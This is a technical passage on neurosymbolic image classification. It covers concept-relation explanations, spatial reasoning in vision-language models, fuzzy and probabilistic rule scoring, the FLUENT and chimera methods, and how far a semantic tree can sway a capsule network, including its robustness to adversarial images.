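In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) explain a trained network's decisions by computing relations between the image regions that influenced them. Their post-hoc method, CoReX, first locates the concepts that contributed most to the network's decision on each picture. It does this with Concept Relevance Propagation, the technique Achtibat and colleagues used to find the woodpecker's dotted plumage. CoReX then draws a polygon around each concept and works out how the polygons are placed relative to one another, using the nine-intersection model, a grid of eight directions, and a few classes of distance. Finally, a rule-learning program looks for logical rules that divide the pictures as the network did. People can name the concepts by looking at typical examples.

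One test used 161 pictures of teapots and 170 of vases. The two classes can share concepts such as handles and painted flowers, so the position of the parts may be what separates them. In simplified notation, the example rule is

$$\text{teapot} \leftarrow \text{spout}(s) \wedge \text{handle}(h) \wedge \text{right of}(s,h)$$

Readers can understand this rule immediately, but Finzel and colleagues point out that it is true only of teapots that face right. Left-facing teapots need another rule.

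In a second case, the network correctly recognised a teapot, but the explanation failed to put it in that class. The spout was not among the concepts most relevant to the network's decision on that picture, so CoReX left it out of the list of facts, and the rule that covers the most teapots could not apply. Selecting concepts by relevance is sensible for explaining a network, but it means the list cannot be read like the output of a detector, which is supposed to report whether a spout is there. The absence of "spout" from the list is no evidence that the teapot lacks one.

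### Asking a model where things are

A builder can ask a model trained on pictures and text whether the mug is left of the plate, instead of calculating it from geometry, but how well this works depends heavily on the kind of model. CLIP and similar models turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, then score how well they match by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten of these models on pairs of photographs that show the same object to the left of another in one and to the right in the other. Given a caption, the models chose the matching photograph 50.2% of the time on average, which is no better than chance.

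For these photographs, the picture's list of numbers contains the information. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou isolated the part of the list that reverses sign when the picture is mirrored. A small predictor trained on that part could tell left from right 77% to 99% of the time, depending on the encoder. But a search through a million captions found wording that could extract the information for only one of ten encoders. More of the information was lost on artificial pictures with two objects on a plain background. The list showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine encoders it didn't show which object was in which position.

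An encoder has separate features for each small patch of a picture before it compresses the picture into a single list, and these patch features keep the positions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used them to compute the average position of each of two named objects, weighting every patch by how well it matched the name, and then compared the two averages. The method took no training and was right 89% to 99% of the time when choosing between a photograph and its mirror image.

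Comparing box centres from an open-vocabulary detector worked just as well, scoring 99.0% on the clean photographs. On Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a benchmark of ordinary, cluttered photographs, it scored 77.5%, and the detector gave no answer when it couldn't find one of the objects. The geometric comparison is therefore nearly perfect when the objects are easy to find. Some errors on harder pictures may be due to the labels, since Servant, Clément and colleagues (2025) note in *Contrastive Learning of Image Representations Guided by Spatial Relations* that datasets of spatial relations contain many wrong or ambiguous ones.

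Conversational vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words, do much better than CLIP. Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, gave them 895 yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs, chosen to need several steps. Seven models scored between 72% and 81%, and a small model trained further on similar questions reached 85%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 63%. Most of the models are biased towards "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 88% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 67% of those whose answer was "no". In a hybrid, this bias would add relations that aren't in the picture, and the digit templates can't reject them, because an extra relation never lowers a match.

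The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a general procedure for verifying the answer raised Gemini's score on 100 VSR items from 44% to 87%, but the same kind of procedure lowered Mistral's from 73% to 70%. Anyone using such a model as a detector therefore has to test the exact prompt, and retest it after changing the model.

### When the object stays the same and the relations change

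Turning a teapot round moves the spout from the right of the handle to the left. A rule could allow both positions, but it would then exclude very little. A relation that holds in both views, such as "the body is between the spout and the handle", is better. "Inside" and "touching" also hold when a flat picture is rotated, mirrored or enlarged.

A rule that ignores rotation can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, so some classes need relations that depend on orientation. Whoever writes the rules has to decide for each class whether orientation helps define it. "Left" is also ambiguous, because the left side of a chair may be the viewer's left or the chair's own. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use the viewer's left throughout, but Servant and colleagues found that datasets use different frames of reference for different relations. Rules written for one frame will fail on pictures labelled in the other.

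A change of viewpoint causes more problems because it can alter sizes and distances as well as directions. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) describes a pink cube that has to pass between a cylinder and a sphere. On the ground, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube is 1.12, so the cube fits. In the picture, the gap is 60 pixels wide and the cube is 132, because the cube is nearer the camera. A rule that compares widths in pixels gives the wrong answer, as did Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

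Dan tested the three models on statements about five relations in computer-drawn scenes: closer, taller, touching, between, and whether one object fits between two others. For each relation, an obvious measurement in the picture gave the right answer for exactly half the statements. The models, set to a low level of reasoning, got 76% to 86% right. When Dan gave them the objects' coordinates on the ground and a numerical definition of each relation, they got 99% to 100%, so the errors came from recovering the layout from the picture. A written rule would also apply the definitions without error, but a hybrid whose detector outputs flat rectangles would have at least as much difficulty with depth as the models.

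This weakness is easy to miss. When Dan placed the objects at random, the picture measurements for the last four relations matched the truth on 82% to 99% of statements. A hybrid that measures pixels could therefore do well on a test set of ordinary pictures and still fail whenever depth matters.

Relations need to be defined as carefully as they are measured. Dan's "between" requires the middle object to lie within 10 degrees of the line joining the other two, seen from each end, and the models tended to apply the word more loosely. When given coordinates but no numerical definition, they still made errors on "between", and adding the definition removed those errors. Dan also discarded borderline statements, such as those with angles between 10 and 30 degrees. The near-perfect scores are therefore for clear cases, while a program that has to classify every picture must also handle borderline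 ones.

Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, removes the evidence. In some of Dan's scenes, a third object hides the point where two others touch, and Opus 5.5 was right on only 10% of these. A table of 0s and 1s has the same entry for a hidden wheel as for a missing one. A detector that can output "can't tell", as the open-vocabulary detector did on VSR, at least distinguishes the two cases.

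Redundant evidence also helps when part of an object is hidden. Ben-Yosef and colleagues interpret many small, overlapping regions of an object separately and propose combining the results, so that if one region is hidden, others can still be interpreted. Small regions also vary less from picture to picture. For example, close-ups of the same part of a horse look much more alike than photographs of whole horses do.

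### Five detections at 95%

Even good detectors produce a poor description when a rule needs many of them at once. Suppose a rule needs five parts, each detector is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right in only

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

of pictures. With ten parts the figure is 60%. For all five to be right 95% of the time, each detector would have to be right about 99% of the time. The rule for the 50 km/h sign has eight conditions, four parts and four relations, and if each were independently right 95% of the time, all eight would be right in only 66% of pictures.

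Real errors are rarely independent, since a blurred or dark photograph is hard for every detector. The description would be right 95% of the time if all five detectors failed on the same pictures, and 75% of the time if no two failed on the same picture. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, and to find the true figure a builder has to count how often whole descriptions are right.

When the system misses a part, it also loses that part's relations to the others. Five parts form ten pairs, and each part belongs to four of them, so one miss removes 40% of the pairwise relations. The 6 with a gap in its loop lost relations this way.

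Some errors, however, affect the result much more than others. A missed red ring makes a strict rule fail but has little effect on template matching, because the signs for 30, 50 and 80 all lose the same entries and the digits can still distinguish them. If the detector reads the 5 as a 3, both methods are likely to output "30".

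## Scoring a rule when the detections may be wrong

A strict rule needs a yes or no for each condition, but most detectors output a number. If the detectors give "spout" 0.9 and "handle" 0.6, a program that applies a teapot rule has to combine the two numbers into one score, which it can do with fuzzy logic or probability.

### Three readings of "and"

Fuzzy logic works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) lists the three common formulas for "*a* and *b*", known as the Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz versions:

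$$\min(a,b), \qquad ab, \qquad \max(0,\ a+b-1)$$

For 0.9 and 0.6 they give 0.6, 0.54 and 0.5.

The choice of formula hardly matters for a rule with two conditions, but it matters a lot for a rule with eight, like the one for the 50 km/h sign. If each of the eight conditions has a degree of 0.9, the minimum is 0.9, the product is 0.43 and the third formula gives 0.2. With ten such conditions, the third formula gives 0. The drawback of the minimum is that it depends only on the weakest condition, so a picture with one condition at 0.6 and seven at 1 scores the same as a picture with all eight at 0.6.

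If the two numbers are probabilities, the formulas correspond to different assumptions about how the conditions overlap. The probability of having both a spout and a handle is at least 0.5 and at most 0.6, and it is 0.54 if the two are independent. The same three formulas gave the earlier figures for five detectors at 95% (95%, 77% and 75%). If the numbers are degrees of fit, as with a fuzzy "right of", the formulas don't correspond to such assumptions, and the minimum is a reasonable choice.

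Fuzzy scores can also depend on a rule's wording. The degree of "not *a*" is usually 1 − *a*. If "spout" has degree 0.5, the contradiction "spout and not spout" scores 0.5 with the minimum and 0.25 with the product. The third formula correctly gives 0, but if "spout" has degree 0.9, it scores "spout and spout" at only 0.8.

Builders who train the detectors through the rule's score must also consider how the score responds to a small change in each detection. The product gives almost no training signal when a degree is close to 0, and the minimum gives one only to the weakest condition. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) shows that the third formula gives none when *a* + *b* is below 1, which is the case for half of all possible pairs. For example, two detectors that both output 0.4 would learn nothing from the rule.

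### Adding up the possibilities

The probabilistic reading considers every combination of concepts that might be true of the picture and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that satisfy the rule:

$$P(r \mid x) = \sum_{c\, \models\, r} P(c \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *r* is the rule and *c* is one combination. Suppose the rule is "spout or handle" and the two detections are independent. The picture has both with probability 0.54, only a spout with probability 0.36 and only a handle with probability 0.06, so the rule's score is their sum, 0.96. No combination satisfies "spout and not spout", so it scores 0. Two rules that mean the same thing always get the same score, because the same combinations satisfy them.

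The plain sum is fast to compute for a rule with a handful of conditions, but each extra concept doubles the number of combinations. The 127 entries of the digit tables would have more than 10³⁸. Marra and colleagues point out that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any logical formula. Some programs compile a rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, after which each new picture takes little work, but the circuit may be enormous. Others compute an upper and a lower bound on the answer and tighten them until the two are close enough.

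A harder problem is that the formula needs a probability for each combination, while the detectors usually supply only one number per concept. Most programs fill this gap by assuming that the concepts are independent once the picture is known, and they multiply:

$$P(c \mid x) = \prod_i P(c_i \mid x)$$

Marra and colleagues stress that this is a modelling choice and that other hybrids do without it. It is very common, though, and is the default in popular languages for writing hybrids, such as DeepProbLog and Scallop.

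Suppose a blurred speed-limit sign begins with either a 3 or an 8, and the detector for each digit outputs 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25 for each of the four combinations, including "both" and "neither", so the statement "exactly one of them is there" scores only 0.5. The score reaches 1 only if one detector outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, but the picture is too blurred to justify that certainty.

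van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that training pushes such networks towards this false certainty. Faronius and Dos Martires objected that the setting of the proof was not typical of hybrids. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied with an experiment on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s. The training labels state only whether the two digits differ, so a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets all the labels right. With nothing to decide between the two readings, a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of one half. All 20 networks that assumed independence learned the labels, but 11 of them settled confidently on the swapped digits. A network with a separate output for each of the four combinations,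 trained with a different loss, did divide its probability equally between the two readings. That solution doesn't extend to many concepts, because the number of outputs doubles with each one.

When a picture leaves no doubt about any concept, the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, and a network that assumes independence can represent them. It may still fail to learn them, as happened with the 11 networks that swapped the digits. When something is blurred or hidden, such a network may be unable to represent the correct probabilities, and a good estimate of uncertainty matters most in these cases.

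### Weighing each detector by its record

Mirhaji and colleagues use the probabilistic reading in FLUENT, their method for choosing which expert-written rule best explains a picture. A classifier first labels the picture, and a separate detector for each concept answers yes or no. FLUENT then gives every rule a weight:

$$w(r,x) = P(\hat{\ell} \mid \ell_r) \sum_{c\, \models\, r}\ \prod_{i \in r} P(\hat{c}_i \mid c_i)\, P(c_i)$$

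The first factor is how often the classifier outputs the label it gave, ℓ̂, for pictures that belong to the rule's class, ℓ_r. Inside the sum, *P*(ĉ_i | c_i) is how often the detector for concept *i* gives this answer when the true value is c_i, and *P*(c_i) is how common that value is. The product covers only the concepts the rule mentions. Dividing a rule's weight by the total gives its confidence, and the rule with the highest confidence becomes the explanation.

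The error rates come from counts on labelled test pictures. Detector outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "yes", so FLUENT accounts for a detector's general reliability but not its confidence on a given picture.

The rule for bumble bees has only two conditions, a fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs. In the bee data, about 2/3 of the bees have fuzzy bodies and 1/3 have dense leg hair. Suppose, as made-up error rates, that every detector is right 90% of the time and that the classifier is too, with its errors divided equally between the other two groups. For a photograph labelled "bumble bee", with "yes" for the fuzzy body and "no" for the dense hair, the weight is

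$$0.9 \times \left(0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \times \left(0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 0.324$$

Hairy leg bees have fuzzy bodies and dense leg hair. Their rule scores 0.05 × (0.9 × 2/3) × (0.1 × 1/3) = 0.001, and the rule for green metallic sweat bees scores far less, so the bumble bee rule has a confidence of over 99%.

Suppose the leg-hair detector wrongly outputs "yes". The weights become 0.036 for the bumble bee and 0.009 for the hairy leg bee, so the correct rule still wins with 80%. But if that detector had been right 98% of the time on its test pictures, the same mistake would make the hairy leg rule win with 58%, even though the classifier identified the bee correctly. FLUENT is therefore vulnerable to a detector that did well on its test pictures but does worse in the field.

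The green bee's rule requires pollen on the hind legs and a green head and thorax, and excludes a fuzzy body and dense leg hair. Take a green bee with no visible pollen, for which the classifier and all four detectors give correct answers. With the first set of error rates, the weights are

$$\text{green bee: } 0.9 \times 0.033 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 \approx 0.0016$$

$$\text{bumble bee: } 0.05 \times 0.067 \times 0.6 \approx 0.0020$$

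FLUENT would explain this smooth green bee as a bumble bee, partly because the bumble bee rule doesn't mention green, so the green head doesn't count against it. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unmentioned concepts can favour shorter rules. If every rule had to account for all four detections, confidence in the green bee would rise from 43% to 77%.

The independence assumption causes the rest of the error. Multiplying the frequencies of the separate concepts gives the bumble bee's combination an estimated frequency 18 times that of the green bee's (4/9 against 2/81), although the test set has 200 photographs of each group. With the true proportions, the green bee's confidence would be 99%.

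### FLUENT on drawn patterns

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained backbones. The first test set had 300 computer-drawn patterns, with 3 classes, 16 concepts and 6 rules. Using the chosen rule's class instead of the classifier's prediction raised accuracy most with ResNet-50, from 39.0%, not much better than guessing among three classes, to 85.3%. With two other ResNets the gain was about 27 points. For the nine backbones whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate, the chosen rule's class was within 0.7 points of the classifier's accuracy.

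The concept detectors used the same ResNet-50 features as the classifier and were right 79.9% of the time, so the features contained much of the necessary information. The classifier had apparently failed to learn how the concepts combine into classes, which the rules specify. These conditions are ideal for rules, however, because every pattern fits a rule.

The gain is also fragile. When Mirhaji and colleagues estimated how common each concept is from 20% of the training pictures instead of 10%, no estimate changed by more than 0.012, yet the 85.3% fell to 77.7%. Many of the choices between rules must have been very close.

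Each class has two rules, so FLUENT can get the class right and still give the wrong explanation. Mirhaji and colleagues compared two versions of the ConvNeXt V2-L backbone, one trained only to fill in hidden parts of pictures and the other also trained on labelled pictures.

| | With labelled pictures | Hidden parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label correct | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Concept detections correct | 93.3% | 56.9% |
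| Chosen rule correct | 93.7% | 54.0% |

Half of the pictures in each concept test contain the concept, so 56.9% is only slightly better than chance. With the second version, FLUENT chose a rule of the right class for 94.0% of the patterns. Picking one of that class's two rules at random would have given the right rule about 47% of the time. The explanations were hardly better than random, and someone who checked only the labels would not have noticed the problem.

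Better concept detectors are the obvious remedy. Training each detector on 500 positive examples instead of 100, with an equal number of negative examples, improved the choice of rule for all 12 backbones. For ResNet-50, the share of correct rules rose from 35.3% to 69.7%. Each rule contains eight concepts, so even small improvements in the detectors add up.

### FLUENT on photographs of bees

The second test used 600 photographs of three groups of bees, with four concepts and one rule per group. The rules gave worse labels than the classifier with every backbone, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. The best result, with a backbone called Swin-B, was 98.2% for the rules and 99.7% for the classifier.

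With the better version of ConvNeXt V2-L, the classifier labelled 598 of the 600 photographs correctly, but FLUENT chose a rule from the right group for only 515. FLUENT's rule came from a different group than the classifier's label on 83 photographs. Since 598 − 515 is also 83, FLUENT replaced a right answer with a wrong one in all of these cases.

Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that the concept detectors did well on selected pictures that showed the concepts clearly, but less well on field photographs, where a leg may be hidden or the pollen may have come off. Another possible cause is the formula, which can choose the wrong rule even when all the detectors are right, as in the green bee calculation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

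The confidence did not reliably indicate whether a rule was correct. It averaged 0.967 with ConvNeXt V2-L, where 85.8% of the rules were correct, but only 0.770 with ResNet-50, where 87.8% were correct. Across the 12 backbones, higher average confidence tended to go with better rules, but that doesn't tell a user which individual explanations to doubt. Mirhaji and colleagues advise against using an untested confidence threshold to decide which explanations to show.

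A more basic problem with the bee results is that nobody checked which concepts are visible in each photograph. Every bumble bee counts as having a fuzzy body and nothing else, and every green bee counts as carrying pollen. A rule therefore counts as correct if it is the rule for the correct group, whether or not its statements are true of the photograph. All 600 photographs were also among those used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and 447 appear to come from the same observation as a training picture. Each result comes from a single training run. The bee figures are therefore probably somewhat better than FLUENT would achieve on new photographs, though Mirhaji and colleagues give no corrected figures.

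Even a correct rule would not show how the classifier reached its label. FLUENT is a post-hoc method, and Mirhaji and colleagues say that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. The classifier never uses the concept detectors. However, its label is part of every rule's weight, so a rule may agree with the label largely because the label helped to select it. FLUENT also leaves the classifier's label unchanged, so on the 83 photographs where the label and the rule disagreed, a user would see one group named as the label and another group's rule as the explanation.

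### Learning what a broken rule looks like

Sometimes the aim is to find pictures that break a rule, such as "if there is a baby seat, there is a baby". A rule of the form "if A then B" is broken only when A is present and B is absent. Assuming independence, the probability of that is

$$p_A\,(1 - p_B)$$

If the seat has probability 0.8 and the baby 0.3, the rule is broken with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. A network could instead be trained to recognise broken rules directly, but ordinary training pictures may contain few or no examples of them. A network that sees only pictures in which the rule holds can get every training example right by always answering that it holds.

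Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, get around this by recombining features from different pictures. They join a network's internal features for a picture with a baby seat to its features for another picture without a baby. Both pictures' labels are known, so it follows that the pair breaks the rule. They call such a pair a chimera. The method doesn't create new pictures, and when the system is in use, both sets of features come from the same picture.

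A rule can contain smaller statements joined by "and", "or" or "if". Ascárate and colleagues trained a small network for each of these connectives, so the system also outputs a score for every part of the rule. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture that breaks the rule scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The single network in the table was also trained on chimeras, but it judged each rule as a whole.

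| Test data | Independence formula | Networks for each connective | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, drawn videos of colliding shapes | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.829 |
| OpenImages, photographs | 0.821 | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| VidOR, videos made by ordinary users | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.708 |

The same system trained without chimeras scored 0.500 on all three. Since the single network did nearly as well as the full system, almost all of the improvement comes from the chimeras rather than from following the structure of the rule. Following the structure still shows which part of a rule failed. But trained networks now produce the scores of the parts, so a person can no longer check them by multiplying a few probabilities, as with the formula.

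Ascárate and colleagues attribute the formula's weakness mainly to the independence assumption. They cite CLEVR, a set of still pictures of simple shapes, where the formula scored 0.9995. The rules there concern facts such as whether there is a blue sphere, which are roughly independent. In the videos, the rules concern collisions and their timing, which depend heavily on each other. But collisions are also harder to detect. In the videos, the detector for collisions between spheres and cubes had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.991 for the blue sphere detector. The trained networks can also use all the features of the picture, while the formula gets only one probability per concept. The comparison therefore shows that recombined training works better than the formula, but not how much of the difference is due to the independence assumption.

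Some pictures that broke a rule were ordinary. The OpenImages labels mark every skyscraper as a building too, so no picture could break the rule "if there is a skyscraper, there is a building". Ascárate and colleagues reversed such rules, so a photograph of an ordinary house violates "if there is a building, there is a skyscraper". The score of 0.911 on that rule, against 0.869 for the formula, measures how well the system detects that a building isn't a skyscraper.

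## Adding the rules' vote to the network's vote

In fusion, the rules' scores count towards the total that decides the label, so the rules can change the label, unlike in FLUENT. Shi and colleagues built their Semantic Computing Network this way because the semantic tree alone got only 63% of images right. They paired the tree with a capsule network, a neural network whose units, called capsules, each output a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of a single number. The vector's direction describes properties of a part or object, such as its tilt. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the score for that part or object being present.

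For each class *j*, the tree's match *d* goes through a softmax to give *p*, the capsule's length gives *q*, and the program adds them with fixed weights:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{d_j}}{\sum_i e^{d_i}}, \qquad o_j = 0.6\,p_j + 0.4\,q_j$$

The weights seem to give the tree the larger say. Shi and colleagues describe it as doing the main part of the recognition.

### How far the tree can move the answer

Shi and colleagues don't report how often the tree changes the answer, but their formulas put a limit on it. The calculation below is not in their paper.

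A match always lies between 0 and 1. The tree therefore favours class *a* over class *b* most strongly when *a* matches perfectly and the other nine digits don't match at all. The difference between their scores is then

$$p_a - p_b = \frac{e-1}{e+9} \approx 0.147$$

Multiplied by 0.6, this adds 0.088 to *a*'s lead in the final score. The network's scores are multiplied by 0.4, so a lead of 0.22 for *b* in the network cancels it. If the network scores "6" more than 0.22 above "9", the program will not answer "9", whatever shapes the tree contains. With 43 kinds of sign, the softmax divides its probability among more classes, and the limit drops to about 0.06.

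Actual matches are much less extreme. In the earlier made-up example, a clean 9 matched the template for 9 at 1 and the template for 6 at 0.53. If the other eight digits match at 0.5, the tree's scores are 0.154 for "9" and 0.096 for "6", and a lead of 0.09 for "6" in the network is enough to cancel that difference. Capsule networks normally train towards a length of at least 0.9 for the right class and at most 0.1 for the others, a lead of 0.8. So the tree can decide between classes that the network scores almost equally, but it can't overturn a wrong answer that the network gives confidently.

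The tree's vote is weak because of the softmax. The tree's matches differ by at most 1, so the softmax turns them into probabilities that differ by at most a factor of 2.7, whereas a network's raw scores typically differ by 5 or 10. Multiplying the matches by ten first would make the tree's probabilities differ more. But in the same example, the tree's lead for "9" would then add 0.56 to the total, more than the network could cancel even with scores of 1 and 0. This would probably make the sum much less accurate, since the tree is wrong about 37% of images, so the sum may well be accurate because the tree's vote is weak.

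All this applies to the formulas in the 2018 preprint. The version that Shi and colleagues published in *Neurocomputing* in 2021, with a partly different list of authors, may use different ones.

### A loss with a switch in it

The tree is also supposed to guide the network's training. For this, Shi and colleagues multiply the loss of the combined score by a weight that depends on how well each part is doing:

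$$L = \frac{L_{\text{sum}}}{1+e^{100(0.5-\tau)}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{L_{\text{tree}}}{L_{\text{tree}}+L_{\text{net}}}$$

The three losses on the right apply the same formula to *o*, *p* and *q*. It squares the amount by which the correct class's value falls below 0.9, adds half the square of the amount by which each incorrect class's value exceeds 0.1, and averages the result over a batch of training images. When the tree's loss is lower than the network's, τ is below 0.5 and the weight falls towards zero, so the network should learn little from a batch that the tree already handles better. The factor of 100 makes the weight almost an on-off switch, rising from 0.007 at τ = 0.45 to 0.993 at τ = 0.55.

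Once the network has learned anything, however, the switch is almost never off. With ten classes, the tree's score for the right class can't exceed *e*/(*e* + 9), or 0.23, so even if every match is ideal, its loss can't fall below (0.9 − 0.23)², or about 0.45 (about 0.70 for the signs). A capsule network that recognises most digits has a much lower loss, so from then on the weight is practically 1 and the tree affects training only through the small term 0.6*p*. Even the early effect is doubtful, because Shi and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels the effect of a weight that stays small.

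Taken literally, the formula also gives the lowest loss to a bad network. The combined score for the right class is at most 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 = 0.54, so *L*_sum is at least 0.13 however good the network is. But if the network is much worse than the tree, the weight is nearly 0, and so is the total loss. Training evidently didn't produce such a network, since the hybrids were accurate. Perhaps the program treated the weight as a constant when it computed the adjustments, which would remove the problem, but the paper doesn't specify this.

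An ordinary capsule network's loss stops pushing the correct class's score up once it reaches 0.9. In the hybrid, the combined score never reaches 0.9, so the loss keeps pushing. This would change the network's training even if the tree gave every class the same score. The effect is less dramatic than the previous one, but it matters more for interpreting the results.

As evidence that the tree guides the network, Shi and colleagues show the first layer's feature maps (each filter's grid of activations) for a handwritten 6. All 256 maps of an ordinary capsule network contain edges and textures, while many of the hybrid's are blank. The researchers interpret the hybrid's other maps as what is left of the digit after removing the shapes that the tree covers. But the network receives the whole image, and the tree's scores are added only at the end. The maps for one digit can't show whether the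 tree guides the network or the blank maps are a side effect of the altered loss.

### Results from 2018

The blank maps suggested that the network was larger than necessary, so Shi and colleagues reduced the number of filters. With the full training sets, the hybrid was more accurate than the capsule network at all five sizes they tested. The best hybrid for digits had a quarter of the original filters and used 7% of the original capsule network's computation. The best for signs had an eighth of the filters and used 4% of the computation.

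As they then reduced the training set from 10,000 digits to 2,000, the hybrid's accuracy barely changed, while the capsule network's fell sharply. With half of the sign data, about 17,400 pictures, the hybrid was almost 10 percentage points more accurate.

These comparisons with less data are between a shrunken hybrid and a full-sized capsule network. Smaller networks are often less prone to memorising a small training set, so some of the hybrid's advantage may come from its size. A fair control would be the same small network trained with the same loss, but with a constant 0.1 per digit in place of the tree's scores. An even easier test would be to switch off the tree in a trained hybrid and count how many answers change. The tree's votes alone could produce a 10-point lead on signs only if the network's highest score were within about 0.06 of another class's score on at least a tenth of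 the test pictures. That is possible, but the changes in size and loss seem more likely to explain much of the lead.

The most striking gains were on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that a network misclassifies them but people don't. The simplest method, FGSM, computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker raises a network's loss, then shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. BIM does this in several smaller steps (two here). The number after each method in the table is the size of the shift, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

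| Altered images | Ordinary network | Capsule network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM 0.1 | 89.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Digits, FGSM 0.3 | 14.6% | 42.2% | 92.6% |
| Digits, BIM 0.3 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 83.1% |
| Signs, FGSM 0.03 | 29.3% | 59.5% | 73.7% |
| Signs, BIM 0.05 | 10.7% | 29.9% | 33.7% |

The hybrid for digits had trained on only 5,000 images and the capsule network on all 60,000. Shi and colleagues credit the tree, arguing that the attacks don't affect it directly because people can still read the altered images. But they don't report the tree's own accuracy on those images, and specks of noise could easily disrupt a program that thins strokes and looks for closed loops.

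The figures make the explanation hard to accept. The tree got 63% of unaltered digits right, and the hybrid got 83% of the most heavily altered ones. Unless the tree somehow does better on altered images, the network must have supplied many of the right answers, so the attack can't have worked very well on it. A successful attack would often have made the network give a wrong class a large lead, and the tree can't overcome a lead above 0.22. Shi and colleagues don't say which network they used to compute the alterations. If it wasn't the one in the hybrid, the table mostly shows that an image made to fool one network often fails to fool another.

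An attack computed from the hybrid's own network would settle this. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) provides more convincing evidence. It describes a road-sign classifier that combines a main network with logical rules about the signs' shapes and contents, and its tests include white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the system works. The classifier withstood these better than the baselines, including networks trained on adversarial images, and stayed highly accurate on ordinary pictures. Rules can therefore help against attacks, but the Semantic Computing Network's results are only weak evidence of this.

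### When the tree and the network disagree

The hybrid got 98.2% of digits right after the mildest alteration, and presumably at least as many before it. The tree got 63%. So on at least 35% of the digits, the hybrid was right while the tree's best match was a different digit. In those cases the tree, which is the readable part of the hybrid, describes an answer the hybrid didn't give, and the reasons for the hybrid's answer are in the network.

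A display that lists the relations supporting the chosen label could hide that the network outvoted the tree, because nearly every class has some relations that hold in the image. Suppose the network outvotes the tree and the program labels a 9 as a 6. The list would still include "loop crossing tail", which is true of the image and of every 6, and a reader would take it for the reason for the label.

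Agreement also does not mean that the tree caused the answer. But because the combined score is a sum, the program could print exactly how much the network and the tree each contributed. Suppose the network scores "9" at 0.9 and "6" at 0.1, and the tree scores them at 0.154 and 0.096 as before. The network then contributes 0.32 to the lead of "9" over "6", and the tree contributes 0.035, about a tenth of the total. Printing these two numbers and the tree's own first choice would take almost no extra computation and would make every disagreement visible.

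Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a measure for a whole test set. They study classifiers that use named concepts plus a "sidechannel", an extra path carrying numbers that have no names. One of the designs they cover simply adds the two scores, as fusion does. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same when a value that doesn't depend on the picture replaces the sidechannel's output. If one counts the capsule network as the sidechannel, the Semantic Computing Network could score at most about 65% on digits, because switching the network off leaves only the tree. (A score from 1,000 test pictures is uncertain by about 4 points either way, by the inequality that Debot and Marra use, though their worked example has 2.)

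The models Debot and Marra tested had low scores when trained only for accuracy, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts contain everything necessary. They then added a training term that penalises differences between the predictions with and without the sidechannel. In a simple linear model for photographs of celebrities, the largest weights for predicting "young" moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. It is therefore hard to guess from a model's accuracy how much it needs to rely on the sidechannel.

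Their digit experiment may also help explain why the tree needed help. A weighted sum of concepts can't express "one or the other but not both", so models limited to such sums used the sidechannel to compensate. The accurate ones depended on it almost entirely, and those that didn't depend on it were inaccurate. When Debot and Marra gave one model better rules, taken from decision trees, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of the sidechannel. The digit templates are also weighted sums, so some of what the capsule network adds may be logic that the templates lack, such as the optional bar on a 7, rather than features that people can't describe.

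Another way to reduce the dependence is to switch the extra path off at random during training. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), doing this more often increased the concepts' share in the decision. The paper notes that when this share is near zero, correcting a concept by hand has no effect on the answer. Fusion has a similar weakness, since correcting a misread loop changes *p* but not *q*.

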